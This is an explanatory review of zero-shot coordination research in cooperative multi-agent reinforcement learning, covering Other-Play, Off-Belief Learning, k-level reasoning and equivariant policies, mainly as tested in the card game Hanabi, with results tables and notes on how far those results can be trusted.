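# Zero-shot coordination after Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning: levels of reasoning, equivariant policies and diverse partners

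## Cooperating with an unfamiliar partner: the problem, the test game and the two earlier methods

Zero-shot coordination (ZSC) is the task of building agents that train separately and then cooperate well the first time they meet. It belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error from a reward. In ZSC, the whole team shares that reward. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task with the example of self-driving cars that several firms build independently. The cars meet every day in traffic that nobody planned for, so the firms need a learning rule that they can all adopt in advance.

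*Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Hu and Foerster, 2021) defines zero-shot coordination as a setting in which the players agree only on a training procedure, before they know which game they will play. Each then trains alone. At the test they play together without further training, though a strategy with memory can still react to what the partner does during the game. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) formalizes a version in which the players also share no labels for actions and observations, so they cannot agree beforehand to choose "the third one from the left".

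The usual way to train a cooperative team is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself or with the same partners it will have in the test. Self-play rewards any private code the team develops, since every agent that has to read the code learned it in training. In ad hoc teamwork, an older research problem, an agent joins partners that may have been built by any method, such as a robot joining an existing football team, and typically learns about them while playing with them. ZSC is narrower because the partners have also been trained to work with strangers. Its standard measure is cross-play, the average score of teams whose members come from separate training runs of the same method.

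Jakob Foerster co-wrote the 2020 paper and four later ones on new methods. The full paper *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Cui and colleagues, 2021) and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) came mainly from researchers at Facebook AI Research. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) was a collaboration between FLAIR, Foerster's Oxford lab, and Microsoft Research. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) brought together researchers from FLAIR, Meta AI, Mosaic ML, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. In 2026 Foerster is founding director of BOLD, a lab that joins FLAIR with four other British research groups, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches*.

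### The lever game

A small game from the 2020 paper shows why self-play goes wrong. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. Nine levers are labelled 1 and the tenth is labelled 0.9. If both players choose the same lever, they earn the number on it. Otherwise they earn nothing.

Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine levers marked 1 and earn the full point every time. Which one they settle on depends on chance during training, so a separately trained team will probably settle on another. When players from two such teams are paired, they match with probability 1/9, for an expected reward of about 0.11. They would earn 0.9 for certain if both took the odd lever, but training that maximises the team's own reward will never lead to that choice, because teammates who train together can earn 1 by agreeing on any other lever.

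A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping the labels of the nine equal levers. Picking one of these levers is an arbitrary convention, a choice or signal whose meaning arose by chance in one run, so outsiders cannot interpret it.

In longer games, the right choice depends on what has already happened. An agent's action-observation history is the record of everything it has observed and done since the game began. Its policy is the rule that maps this history to an action, or to a probability for each possible action.

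### Hanabi

Most of the evidence on ZSC comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a benchmark for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5 and earns a point for each card on the stacks, so a perfect game scores 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and can see their partner's hand but not their own.

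On each turn a player gives a hint, discards or plays. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand, for instance "your second and fifth cards are green". Each hint uses one of the team's eight shared hint tokens, and discarding a card returns one. A play succeeds if the card is the next one in its colour's stack; if not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Completing a stack also returns a token. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the deck has run out and everyone has had a last turn, or when the team loses its third life. Losing the third life is called bombing out, and the team then scores zero however many cards it had stacked. Some researchers let the team keep its points instead, which raises the average scores they report.

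Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so good teams read more into a hint than its literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player who learns that a card is green. This is grounded information, because it follows from the rules whatever the partner meant. If the team has a convention of naming a card's colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this". A stranger without that convention will miss the second message, or read a different one and lose a life.

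### Other-Play

Other-Play, the method of the 2020 paper, changes who the agent practises with. Write $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ for the expected score when the first player follows policy $\pi^1$ and the second follows $\pi^2$. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest $J$. Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest average

$$\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{\phi \in \Phi} J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of the game's known symmetries, $|\Phi|$ is the number of them, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after the relabelling $\phi$. In training, the method draws the relabelling at random from that set. The agent has to score well on average over all the ways in which an equivalent partner might have broken the ties.

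In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers. A partner who had settled on one of them is now equally likely to pull any of the nine, so an agent that always pulls the same lever marked 1 earns 1/9 on average. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so the shuffle leaves it in place. A policy that pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $p$, and one of the nine otherwise, earns an average of $0.9p^2 + (1-p)^2/9$ with its relabelled partner, which is highest at $p = 1$. Hu and colleagues also prove that if both players use Other-Play, neither gains by switching to another learning rule, and no other pair of rules with this property earns more. The proof assumes that nothing in the game's description distinguishes one relabelling from another.

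In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 permutations of the five colours. Each agent receives its own random permutation in every training game, so one agent's red may be the other's blue, and a convention that depends on a particular colour no longer helps them score.

The original experiments added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong self-play method. Some agents also had an auxiliary task (AUX) of predicting whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. Each row below covers twelve agents, with three seeds for each of four network designs. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.

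| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + AUX + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Self-play scores hardly differ, while cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. Other-Play accounts for only part of the highest score, since the auxiliary task alone raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play alone.

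The table also matters for reading later work, because the "Other-Play" baseline can refer to quite different agents. Muglich and colleagues compare their method with the agents that scored 15.32. Those agents bombed out in 30.8% of cross-play games and averaged about 22 in the rest. The Off-Belief Learning paper trained new Other-Play agents on its own network and reports 21.77. A conference poster by Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) reports an Other-Play baseline of 23.65. A method that improves on the 15.32 baseline may therefore not improve on the 23.65 one.

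In a small test with people, twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and bombed out in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. These averages include points scored before bombing out, so they are not directly comparable with the cross-play scores above.

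Other-Play needs someone to supply the list of symmetries, which is easy for card colours but hard for most other settings. It also cannot rule out arbitrary conventions that break no symmetry. For example, one of the SAD + Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that stays the same when the colours are permuted.

### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning changes how an agent interprets past moves, and it needs no list of symmetries. At each point in a game, the agent learns what to do as if a fixed policy, $\pi_0$, had made all earlier moves and everyone would play the policy being trained, $\pi_1$, from then on. The fixed policy normally picks legal moves at random, so its hints have no purpose and its moves carry only grounded information.

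For Hanabi, training goes as follows.

1. Random agents play many games. From these games a neural network, the belief model, learns to estimate a player's hidden hand from that player's action-observation history.
2. The agent in training plays a game and chooses an action with its current policy.
3. The belief model draws a hand that the agent might be holding if all past moves had been random. Together with what the agent can see, this gives a complete fictitious state of the game.
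4. A simulator applies the chosen action to the fictitious state. The partner responds there with the current policy, and the simulator carries that move out too. This is the fictitious transition.
5. The rewards from those two moves, plus the estimated value of the position they lead to, become the target for the agent's estimate of how good its action was. The real game continues with the same action, and the procedure repeats at the next turn.

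Off-Belief Learning blocks arbitrary conventions by removing the reward that reinforces them in self-play. Suppose that in self-play an agent, by chance, tends to make some move X when its partner holds a playable card. The partner learns to play the card after seeing X, the team scores, and the reward strengthens both habits. Under Off-Belief Learning, the partner evaluates its response on hands drawn as if X had been chosen at random. Unless X reveals something by the rules, the card in those hands is no more likely to be playable than before. Playing it brings no extra reward on average, so the partner never learns the response and the first agent gains nothing by sending the signal. A hint of "green" still works, because every hand that fits the history has a green card in that position.

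Hu and colleagues prove that Off-Belief Learning has exactly one solution for a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed level of randomness in the policy. Separate runs should therefore arrive at the same policy. They first tested this in a toy game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is. They score 10 points if he is right and minus 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light, which has no penalty and no preset meaning, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Ten self-play runs split over whether the light meant cat or dog, and pairs from different runs scored either 10 or minus 10. With Off-Belief Learning, Alice removed the barrier in every run, and the pair always scored 5.

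A policy that ignores what its partner's choices imply gives up useful information. Off-Belief Learning recovers this information by repeating the procedure in levels. The level 1 policy replaces the random player as $\pi_0$, a new belief model learns from its games, and the level 2 policy trains with that model. A level 2 agent can infer, for example, that a partner who passes up an apparently good move probably has a reason that the agent cannot see. Conventions therefore return, but each develops from the level below rather than by chance. This is exactly true only in theory. In the toy game, the higher levels began to differ between runs because small errors grew from level to level.

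The method requires agents to take turns and see each other's actions, and training needs a simulator that can start from any imagined state and run forward. Cui and colleagues count the simulator requirement as a drawback compared with k-level reasoning, which learns from ordinary play. A computer card game can easily provide such a simulator, but a robot working with a person cannot return the world to an earlier state and change the hidden facts. Hanabi researchers still use the trained agents. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026), for example, uses five levels of them.

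### Three test partners

The Off-Belief Learning paper also tested its agents with three partners made by other methods, and the later papers use the same kinds of partner. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that nearly always points out a playable card by its rank. For example, if the red stack is at 2 and the partner draws the red 3, Rank Bot hints "3" to signal that the partner should play it. Color Bot does roughly the same with colours, because its designers gave it extra reward for colour hints early in training. Clone Bot learned to imitate human moves from 208,974 games on the website Board Game Arena, and serves as a human proxy, a stand-in for human partners.

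| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

A pair of level 1 agents can reach almost 21 points without any conventions. Other-Play scores 22.81 with Rank Bot, but this is weak evidence of cooperation with an unfamiliar partner because Rank Bot is one of the five Other-Play agents in the test. Its score of 8.55 with Clone Bot, the human proxy, is better evidence, and is about half of what level 4 achieves. Even level 4 scores about seven points lower with Clone Bot than with a level 4 partner.

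### What a cross-play score can show

A low cross-play score is clear evidence of failure, because if two runs of the same program cannot cooperate with each other, they are unlikely to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner. A high score is harder to interpret, because most papers vary only the random seed between runs, whereas in the situation that ZSC describes, each firm would write its own code. The self-play agent in the human test had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in seed, yet it bombed out in 85% of its games with people.

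*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether Other-Play's result holds when partners' code differs. The team used Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, and built 22 implementations that differed in details such as network type, learning rate schedule and how the weights were initialized. They trained each with 8 seeds and dropped eleven implementations that played too poorly even with their own training partners. Agents from the other eleven scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one, a difference well within the margin of error.

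That result supports the usual test, within limits. Dropping the weak half is fair, because a developer could do the same by looking at self-play alone. But one team wrote all the variants as changes to one base algorithm, so the study is weaker evidence of what happens when strangers read the same paper and understand it differently. It also covers only one game and one ZSC method, and does not test Off-Belief Learning.

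Partners trained by a different method are a much harder test than partners trained by the same one. *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) paired 128 Hanabi agents from nine training methods. Other-Play with the auxiliary task scored 22.1 with partners trained the same way, but 13.1 with the rest of the pool. Off-Belief Learning scored 24.2 and 5.2 respectively, and only 1.0 with partners from three methods that make no attempt at zero-shot coordination. The paper's own method, also called Any-Play, trains an agent with a partner that keeps switching between styles of play. Its best version had the highest score with partners from other methods, 14.2.

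These averages depend on which agents are in the pool, as Lucas and Allen point out. Well over half of the existing agents they collected used SAD, which Off-Belief Learning does not, so Off-Belief Learning probably looked worse than it would have with a more varied pool. Researchers also disagree about whether such partners are a reasonable test. Cui and colleagues argue that in Hanabi good self-play policies have little in common with policies suited to coordination, and they deliberately leave self-play agents out of their own tests with unfamiliar partners. If they are right, Off-Belief Learning's score of 1.0 with agents that use a private code is not a serious fault, and its 16.76 with Clone Bot better indicates how it would do with people. However, Clone Bot only imitates people, and Lucas and Allen cite experiments in which human players strongly disliked an agent with a leading cross-play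 score and preferred a teammate that had not been optimised for cross-play.

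## Levels of reasoning: training each agent to suit the one below it

K-level reasoning builds a series of agents, starting from a level 0 player that everyone can agree on in advance, usually one that moves at random. Level 1 is the best response to level 0, meaning the policy that scores highest with it as a partner. Level 2 is the best response to level 1, and so on. In a cognitive hierarchy, each agent is instead a best response to a mix of all the levels below it, so a level 3 agent is trained for a partner who may be at level 0, 1 or 2.

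Both models come from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games. Suppose that everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects random picks, averaging 50, chooses 33. Someone who expects the others to choose 33 picks 22. Unlimited reasoning leads to 0, but *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports that people in experiments typically take only one to three steps.

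Hu and colleagues tried both models in Hanabi while developing Other-Play, training one level at a time, and reported that both failed. The fifth level of the cognitive hierarchy averaged 2.04 points in cross-play after several days of training. K-level reasoning peaked at 6.87 points at level 9 and fell to 2.05 at level 10. Cui and colleagues later succeeded with the same idea.

### Why separate runs should agree

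The case for k-level reasoning as a ZSC method has three steps.

1. Level 0 chooses at random among the legal moves, so its moves carry only grounded information.
2. Each level is a best response to the one below, so in principle level 0 determines every level above it.
3. Developers who agree on level 0 and on the number of levels should therefore end up with compatible agents, even if they train separately.

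The first step very nearly holds in Hanabi. A hint must point to at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the receiver's hand, and a random choice among them reveals slightly more than its literal content. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, simulated a partner that hints this way and found that the extra information changed the rate of failed plays by at most about half a percentage point.

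The second step is weaker, because several responses may be equally good. In the lever game, a random partner pulls each of the ten levers equally often. A level 1 player can expect 0.1 points from any lever marked 1 and 0.09 from the odd one, so it settles on one of the nine by chance. Level 2 then picks the same lever as its own level 1, and so does every level above. Hu and colleagues remark that both models would necessarily fail in this game. K-level reasoning can succeed in Hanabi only if the rules break most such ties.

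The definitions alone suggest what the first three levels should learn in Hanabi:

- **Level 1** has a partner that moves at random. The partner's hints are still true, so level 1 learns to play a card when the hints and the visible cards make it likely to be safe. It gains nothing from choosing its own hints well, because the partner ignores them.
- **Level 2** has a partner that plays cards it has good reason to think safe. Level 2 therefore gains by supplying the missing information. If the partner knows that a card is a 3 and the red 3 is playable, the hint "red" earns a point. Level 2 has little reason to look for a purpose in its partner's hints, since level 1 had no incentive to give them one.
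- **Level 3** has a partner that gives hints to get cards played. A hint is now evidence that the card is playable, so level 3 can play it before it knows both colour and rank, and the team saves a hint.

The scores fit this account. In the more successful version that Cui and colleagues trained, level 1 averages 0.03 points with its random partner, level 2 averages 9.95 with level 1, and level 3 averages 19.27 with level 2. In self-play, level 1 of k-level reasoning scores only 3.95, while level 1 of Off-Belief Learning scores 20.92. Off-Belief Learning trains level 1 on the assumption that its partner will play competently in future turns, so training rewards useful hints from the start.

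### Where separate runs diverge

Cui and colleagues first trained the levels in sequence, as Hu and colleagues had done. Each level trained for 24 hours with a fixed copy of the level below. In a second version, Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at once. The table shows how well each version's level 5 agents played with the level 4 agent from their own run and with level 4 agents from other runs.

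| Training | Score with own level 4 | Score with another run's level 4 | Bombing out with own level 4 | Bombing out with another run's level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 22.77 | 17.04 | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| All at once | 23.47 | 23.16 | 0.4% | 0.6% |

With sequential training, pairing level 4 agents from different runs lowers the score by almost six points. The choice of run would not matter if level 0 determined everything above it. Roughly three-quarters of the loss comes from additional games that bomb out, ending with zero points. The 19.8% figure has a margin of ±18.0 percentage points, so a few disastrous pairings probably dominate the average.

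Cui and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting. An agent that trains with one fixed partner learns what to do only in the situations that partner brings about, and a partner from another training run brings about different ones. They checked the agent's estimates of how good each move was when it bombed out. In more than 90% of cases, it rated the fatal play as positive and the other moves, which were safe, as negative. Estimates this wrong suggest that the agent was in a situation it had not learned to judge.

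Even in the sequential version, level 5 agents averaged 17.17 in cross-play with each other, compared with 6.14 for those in the Other-Play paper. Training the levels together raised the average to 22.14, so more than half of the total improvement came from other changes to the training system.

### Training all levels at once

In synchronous training, the agents at all levels start from scratch at the same time, each on its own machine. After every 50 updates, each agent sends a copy of itself to a central server and fetches the latest copy of the agent one level below. All the levels train together for 24 hours, the same time the sequential version spends on a single level, so longer training cannot explain the better results.

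Cui and colleagues think that training with a partner that keeps changing helps. All agents act almost at random at the start and become more decisive as they learn. Taken together, the partners an agent meets during training are therefore more random than the final partner alone. If a partner always hints colours at one stage and always hints ranks at another, its choice looks random over the two stages combined.

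This should expose the agent to a wider range of situations, so fewer of them are new when it meets an unfamiliar partner. It should also make its partner's moves less informative, because the same move may have meant different things at different stages, so the agent relies more on grounded information.

To test the second effect, Cui and colleagues trained belief models to infer hidden cards from the play of level 1 agents, using either the final agent or ten snapshots taken during training. The cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, was 1.58 for the final agent and 1.70 for the snapshots, so the mixture was harder to read. But the test covers only level 1, where hints have no purpose to begin with, and it does not show that less readable partners caused the better cross-play. No experiment in the paper separates this effect from the benefit of wider experience. Later evidence supports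 a role for randomness. Wolski and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the strength of the incentive to act randomly in training can substantially change cross-play scores.

### A best response to the whole hierarchy

Synchronous training leaves one mismatch. Each agent trains with the level below but meets its own level in cross-play. Synchronous k-level reasoning with a best response (SyKLRBR) deals with this by training one more agent alongside the five levels, with partners from all of them. The share of games with level $j$ is

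$$\frac{e^{-1}}{(5-j)!}.$$

Levels 5 and 4 each supply about 37% of the partners, level 3 about 18%, level 2 about 6%, and levels 1 and 0 together less than 2%. Only this extra agent plays in the tests. Cui and colleagues argue that it can adapt to a partner during a game because it has a memory and has trained with different kinds of players.

Cui and colleagues also trained a synchronous cognitive hierarchy, in which the level 5 agent played about 74% of its training games with the weak agents at levels 1 and 2. It never played with level 0, although the standard definition of a cognitive hierarchy includes that level. Cui and colleagues suggest that the weak partners made hints less reliable, which discouraged the agent from giving hints.

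The table compares these agents with the two earlier methods, using the scores that Cui and colleagues report.

| Method | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Rank Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 4.05 | not reported | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.00 |
| Sequential k-level, level 5 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Synchronous k-level, level 5 | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
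| Synchronous cognitive hierarchy, level 5 | 21.42 | 14.13 | 15.12 | 14.59 |
| SyKLRBR | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |

Off-Belief Learning still leads SyKLRBR in cross-play, by 23.76 to 23.29, and by more than four points with Color Bot. SyKLRBR leads by about two and a half points with Rank Bot. It also has the highest score with Clone Bot, which Cui and colleagues present as a new record. But the Off-Belief Learning paper reports a slightly higher score, 16.76, for level 4, so the two methods are best regarded as about equal with Clone Bot.

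The stronger argument for SyKLRBR is that it needs only an agreed level 0, without Other-Play's list of symmetries or Off-Belief Learning's simulator. However, the paper tests it only in Hanabi, where that advantage matters little. The method also requires level 1 to learn something with a random partner, which may be impossible in a task where one player's random moves ruin every attempt.

### Off-Team Learning

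Off-Belief Learning also has trouble with situations unseen in training. Its belief model learns from games played at one level but is used in games played at the next. The mismatch is greatest at level 1, where the belief model learns from random games that score close to zero and then has to predict hands in games that reach 20 points. In *Off-Team Learning* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues propose two remedies.

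The first trains the belief model partly on positions that the next level reaches. The test used a harder version of Hanabi with two lives, in which impossible guesses about a hand could corrupt the training data. The ordinary belief model produced a possible hand at only 83% of steps, and the improved one at more than 99.5%. The cross-play score at level 1 rose from 16.71 to 21.15.

The second remedy is to train the agent in games with other partners, such as those from the levels just above and below. The agent still evaluates its moves on imagined hands, as in ordinary Off-Belief Learning, so it gets used to the situations these partners create without learning their private codes. Training both the agent and the belief models on this wider range of games raised the level 5 cross-play score in standard Hanabi from 23.99 to 24.30.

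The gains with other kinds of partner were modest. Training on 3,200 of Rank Bot's games raised an agent's score with that partner from 14.47, the score for ordinary Off-Belief Learning, to 15.66. The same amount of data from Clone Bot raised the score with Clone Bot from 16.19 to 16.64. The agents also caused about a quarter fewer of the bomb-outs. Being familiar with a partner's situations evidently prevents some serious mistakes, but most of the shortfall remains, probably because the agent has still not learned what the partner's moves signal.

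### Do people play at a particular level?

Game theorists devised levels of reasoning to describe people, and Fukushima and colleagues offer a way to measure which level human Hanabi players resemble. For every card played, they calculate the probability that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. They subtract the actual failure rate from this. The difference, called the convention gap, is large when players succeed with cards that look risky from the literal evidence alone. It rises from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 of Off-Belief Learning to 21.7 at level 5, and is 26.2 for pairs of people.

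Fukushima and Puphal tried to reproduce the human pattern as a mixture of the five levels. No mixture fitted well, and the estimated depth reached the limit of the range they allowed. This does not necessarily mean that people reason more deeply than level 5. Much of the difference between people and the agents comes from one kind of move, in which a hint about one card prompts the partner to play a different one. When people played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint about another card, the literal evidence gave a 69.6% chance of failure, but only 5.7% of these plays failed. The level 5 agents hardly ever make this move. The people in the study played on hanab.live, whose community writes down and teaches its conventions, so they did not have to work out such meanings during the game. K-level agents, which the study did not include, would have to discover the same conventions from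 a random starting point.

Choosing a hint for the action it will produce, the basic idea of level 2, seems to help people. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed 2,040 games in which people played with one of three hand-written agents, assigned at random. Two of the agents chose hints by reasoning about intent, and the third simply gave informative hints. On the literal evidence, the cards people played looked about equally risky in all three groups, but 34.4% of their plays failed with the third agent, compared with 14.4% with the better of the other two.

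### Coordination with better human proxies

Clone Bot is a poor stand-in for a person in one respect, because agents that only imitate human moves often go wrong in positions missing from their data. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stronger proxies and a public test that uses them. They first trained agents to imitate the moves in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitated style. In two-player self-play, the agents scored zero in 11% to 18% of games after imitation alone, and in 0.1% or less after the second stage.

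The proxies still behave much like the people in the data. In the two-player game, they predict 63% of human moves in unseen games, somewhat fewer than the pure imitators, and they give hints about as often as people. Dizdarević and colleagues have not tested the proxies in games with people, a test they call the ultimate validation.

Researchers who enter the challenge may train their agents on 3,079 published human games. They must register in advance, and they get one test of 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server. The first results were as follows.

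| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to an imitator trained on the published games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play (best response to many self-play agents and their earlier versions) | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation followed by self-play, using the published games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
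| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told the conventions | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation of the published games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *Human proxies with each other* | *22.76* | *20.86* |

Off-Belief Learning had the best two-player score without using any human games, and came within two points of the proxies' score with each other. With Clone Bot, the same kind of agent scored only about 16. The comparison is rough because Clone Bot and the challenge's proxies learned from players on different websites, but it suggests that many of the points lost with Clone Bot came from Clone Bot's own mistakes. That is another reason not to read much into a half-point difference with that partner. The challenge did not include k-level reasoning or SyKLRBR, so it is unknown how they would do with the stronger proxies.

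DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played without training on Hanabi. It scored zero in at least half of its two-player games, even when given a description of the conventions. Its three-player score was the highest of any entrant, but that test did not include Off-Belief Learning. The model played only 100 games instead of 1,000, and much stronger language models have appeared since.

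A high score with these proxies may not reflect everything people do. Fukushima and Puphal trained their own imitator on 1,700 of the published games. It kept the most common human convention but lost the one in which a colour hint about one card prompts the play of another. The convention gap for those plays was 61.3 percentage points in people and −5.7 in the imitator. The challenge's two-player proxies learned from about sixty times as many games and then improved through self-play, so they may have kept this convention, but nobody has yet measured this.

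## Equivariant policies: treating interchangeable labels alike

K-level reasoning is meant to keep separate training runs compatible by giving them the same starting point. Muglich and colleagues instead constrain the agent's network so that, if the rules make two colours interchangeable, the network must treat them alike, whatever it learned in training.

### Symmetry groups and equivariance

A game's symmetries form a group. For relabellings, this means that the set includes the relabelling that changes nothing and the reverse of each member, and that applying any two members in turn is equivalent to applying a single member. In Hanabi, the 120 permutations of the colours form a group, which contains smaller groups. For example, if the five colours are arranged in a circle, the five rotations form a group, and adding the five reflections gives a group of ten.

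Write $\tau$ for an agent's action-observation history, $a$ for an action and $g$ for a relabelling. A policy $\pi$ is equivariant under a group $G$ if

$$\pi(g a \mid g\tau) = \pi(a \mid \tau) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in } G.$$

When we relabel everything an agent has seen and done, an equivariant policy relabels its action in the same way. Suppose an agent hints "red" to point out a playable red card. If red and blue swap places throughout the game, an equivariant agent hints "blue". An invariant agent takes the same action as before the swap, so it still hints "red" and points out the wrong cards. If the original action names no colour, such as hinting "3" or playing the second card, both agents repeat it after the swap.

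Other-Play encourages equivariance through its training games, because an agent that treats red and blue differently will confuse a partner whose colours are shuffled. But the network has to learn equivariance from examples. Its structure doesn't force it to treat red and blue alike, so its handling of the two can still differ when training ends.

### The symmetrizer

Muglich and colleagues turn any network $\psi$ into an equivariant one with a formula they call the symmetrizer:

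$$S(\psi)(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\,\psi(L_g x).$$

Here $x$ is the network's input and $|G|$ is the number of relabellings in the group. For each relabelling $g$, the calculation has three steps.

1. $L_g$ relabels the input. If $g$ swaps red and blue, a visible red 3 becomes a blue 3.
2. The network scores every possible action in the relabelled game. It might give the hint "blue" the highest score.
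3. $K_g^{-1}$ translates the scores back, so the score for "blue" now belongs to "red".

The agent then averages the scores over the whole group and acts on the average.

To see why the result is equivariant, relabel the input by some member $h$ of the group, and write $m$ for the combined relabelling $gh$, which applies $h$ first and then $g$:

$$S(\psi)(L_h x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} K_g^{-1}\psi(L_{gh}\,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{m \in G} K_h K_m^{-1}\psi(L_m x) = K_h\,S(\psi)(x).$$

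As $g$ runs through the group, $m$ also takes every value in the group exactly once, so the sum has the same terms in a different order. This would not work for an arbitrary collection of relabellings that doesn't form a group. For example, if the collection held only "change nothing" and one rotation, rotating the input would introduce a double rotation, which is not in the collection, and the average would change. The formula leaves an already equivariant network unchanged because every term in the sum is the same.

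The Hanabi agents also have a memory, a recurrent layer called an LSTM that carries information from turn to turn. Each relabelled input produces its own updated memory. Muglich and colleagues average these memories too, and every relabelled copy starts the next turn from that average. Keeping only the memory from the original input is simpler, but it scored slightly lower in their tests (13.32 against 13.62 for one kind of agent). The drawback of averaging is that the memory cannot record which colour was which, because relabelling an earlier observation leaves the average unchanged. The agent has to get that information from its current observation.

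### Results in Hanabi

The most direct approach, training the symmetrized network from the start, is too slow for a large group because every training step must run every relabelling. Muglich and colleagues propose two faster methods. The first trains with relabellings drawn at random from $G$, as in Other-Play, and applies the symmetrizer afterwards. The second symmetrizes any already trained agent at test time.

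For the first use, they trained ten agents with the group of five rotations and ten with the group of ten permutations. They compared these agents with Hu and colleagues' twelve Other-Play agents, which had trained with all 120 permutations.

| Agents | Cross-play | Bombing out |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 15.32 ± 0.65 | 30.8% |
| Group of 5, then symmetrized | 15.45 ± 0.47 | 24.3% |
| Group of 10, then symmetrized | 16.08 ± 0.42 | 19.7% |

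Both score gains are within the error bars. The comparison is also uneven, because the twelve Other-Play agents use four network designs and the new agents use only one.

The second use gives a cleaner comparison because it tests the same agents before and after. Two of the four kinds of agent are trained with self-play methods, SAD and independent Q-learning (IQL). In IQL, each agent learns the value of its own moves and treats its partner as part of the environment. The table shows the effect of the group of ten.

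| Agents | Cross-play before | Cross-play after | Bombing out before | Bombing out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 ± 0.34 | 3.61 ± 0.39 | 87.2% | 82.0% |
| IQL | 10.53 ± 0.78 | 13.62 ± 0.65 | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| Other-Play | 15.32 ± 0.65 | 16.48 ± 0.53 | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 5 | 23.77 ± 0.06 | 23.89 ± 0.04 | 0.56% | 0.22% |

The gains for SAD and IQL are clearly outside the error bars. For Other-Play the bars just overlap, although the gain is significant at the 1% level in Muglich and colleagues' test. The gain for Off-Belief Learning is significant only at the 10% level, and the group of five did not raise those agents' scores.

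The Other-Play result confirms that training on relabelled games had not made those agents fully equivariant, since the symmetrizer leaves fully equivariant agents unchanged. It also casts doubt on the first use, because the old Other-Play agents scored 16.48 once symmetrized, slightly more than the 16.08 of the agents trained specifically for the same group.

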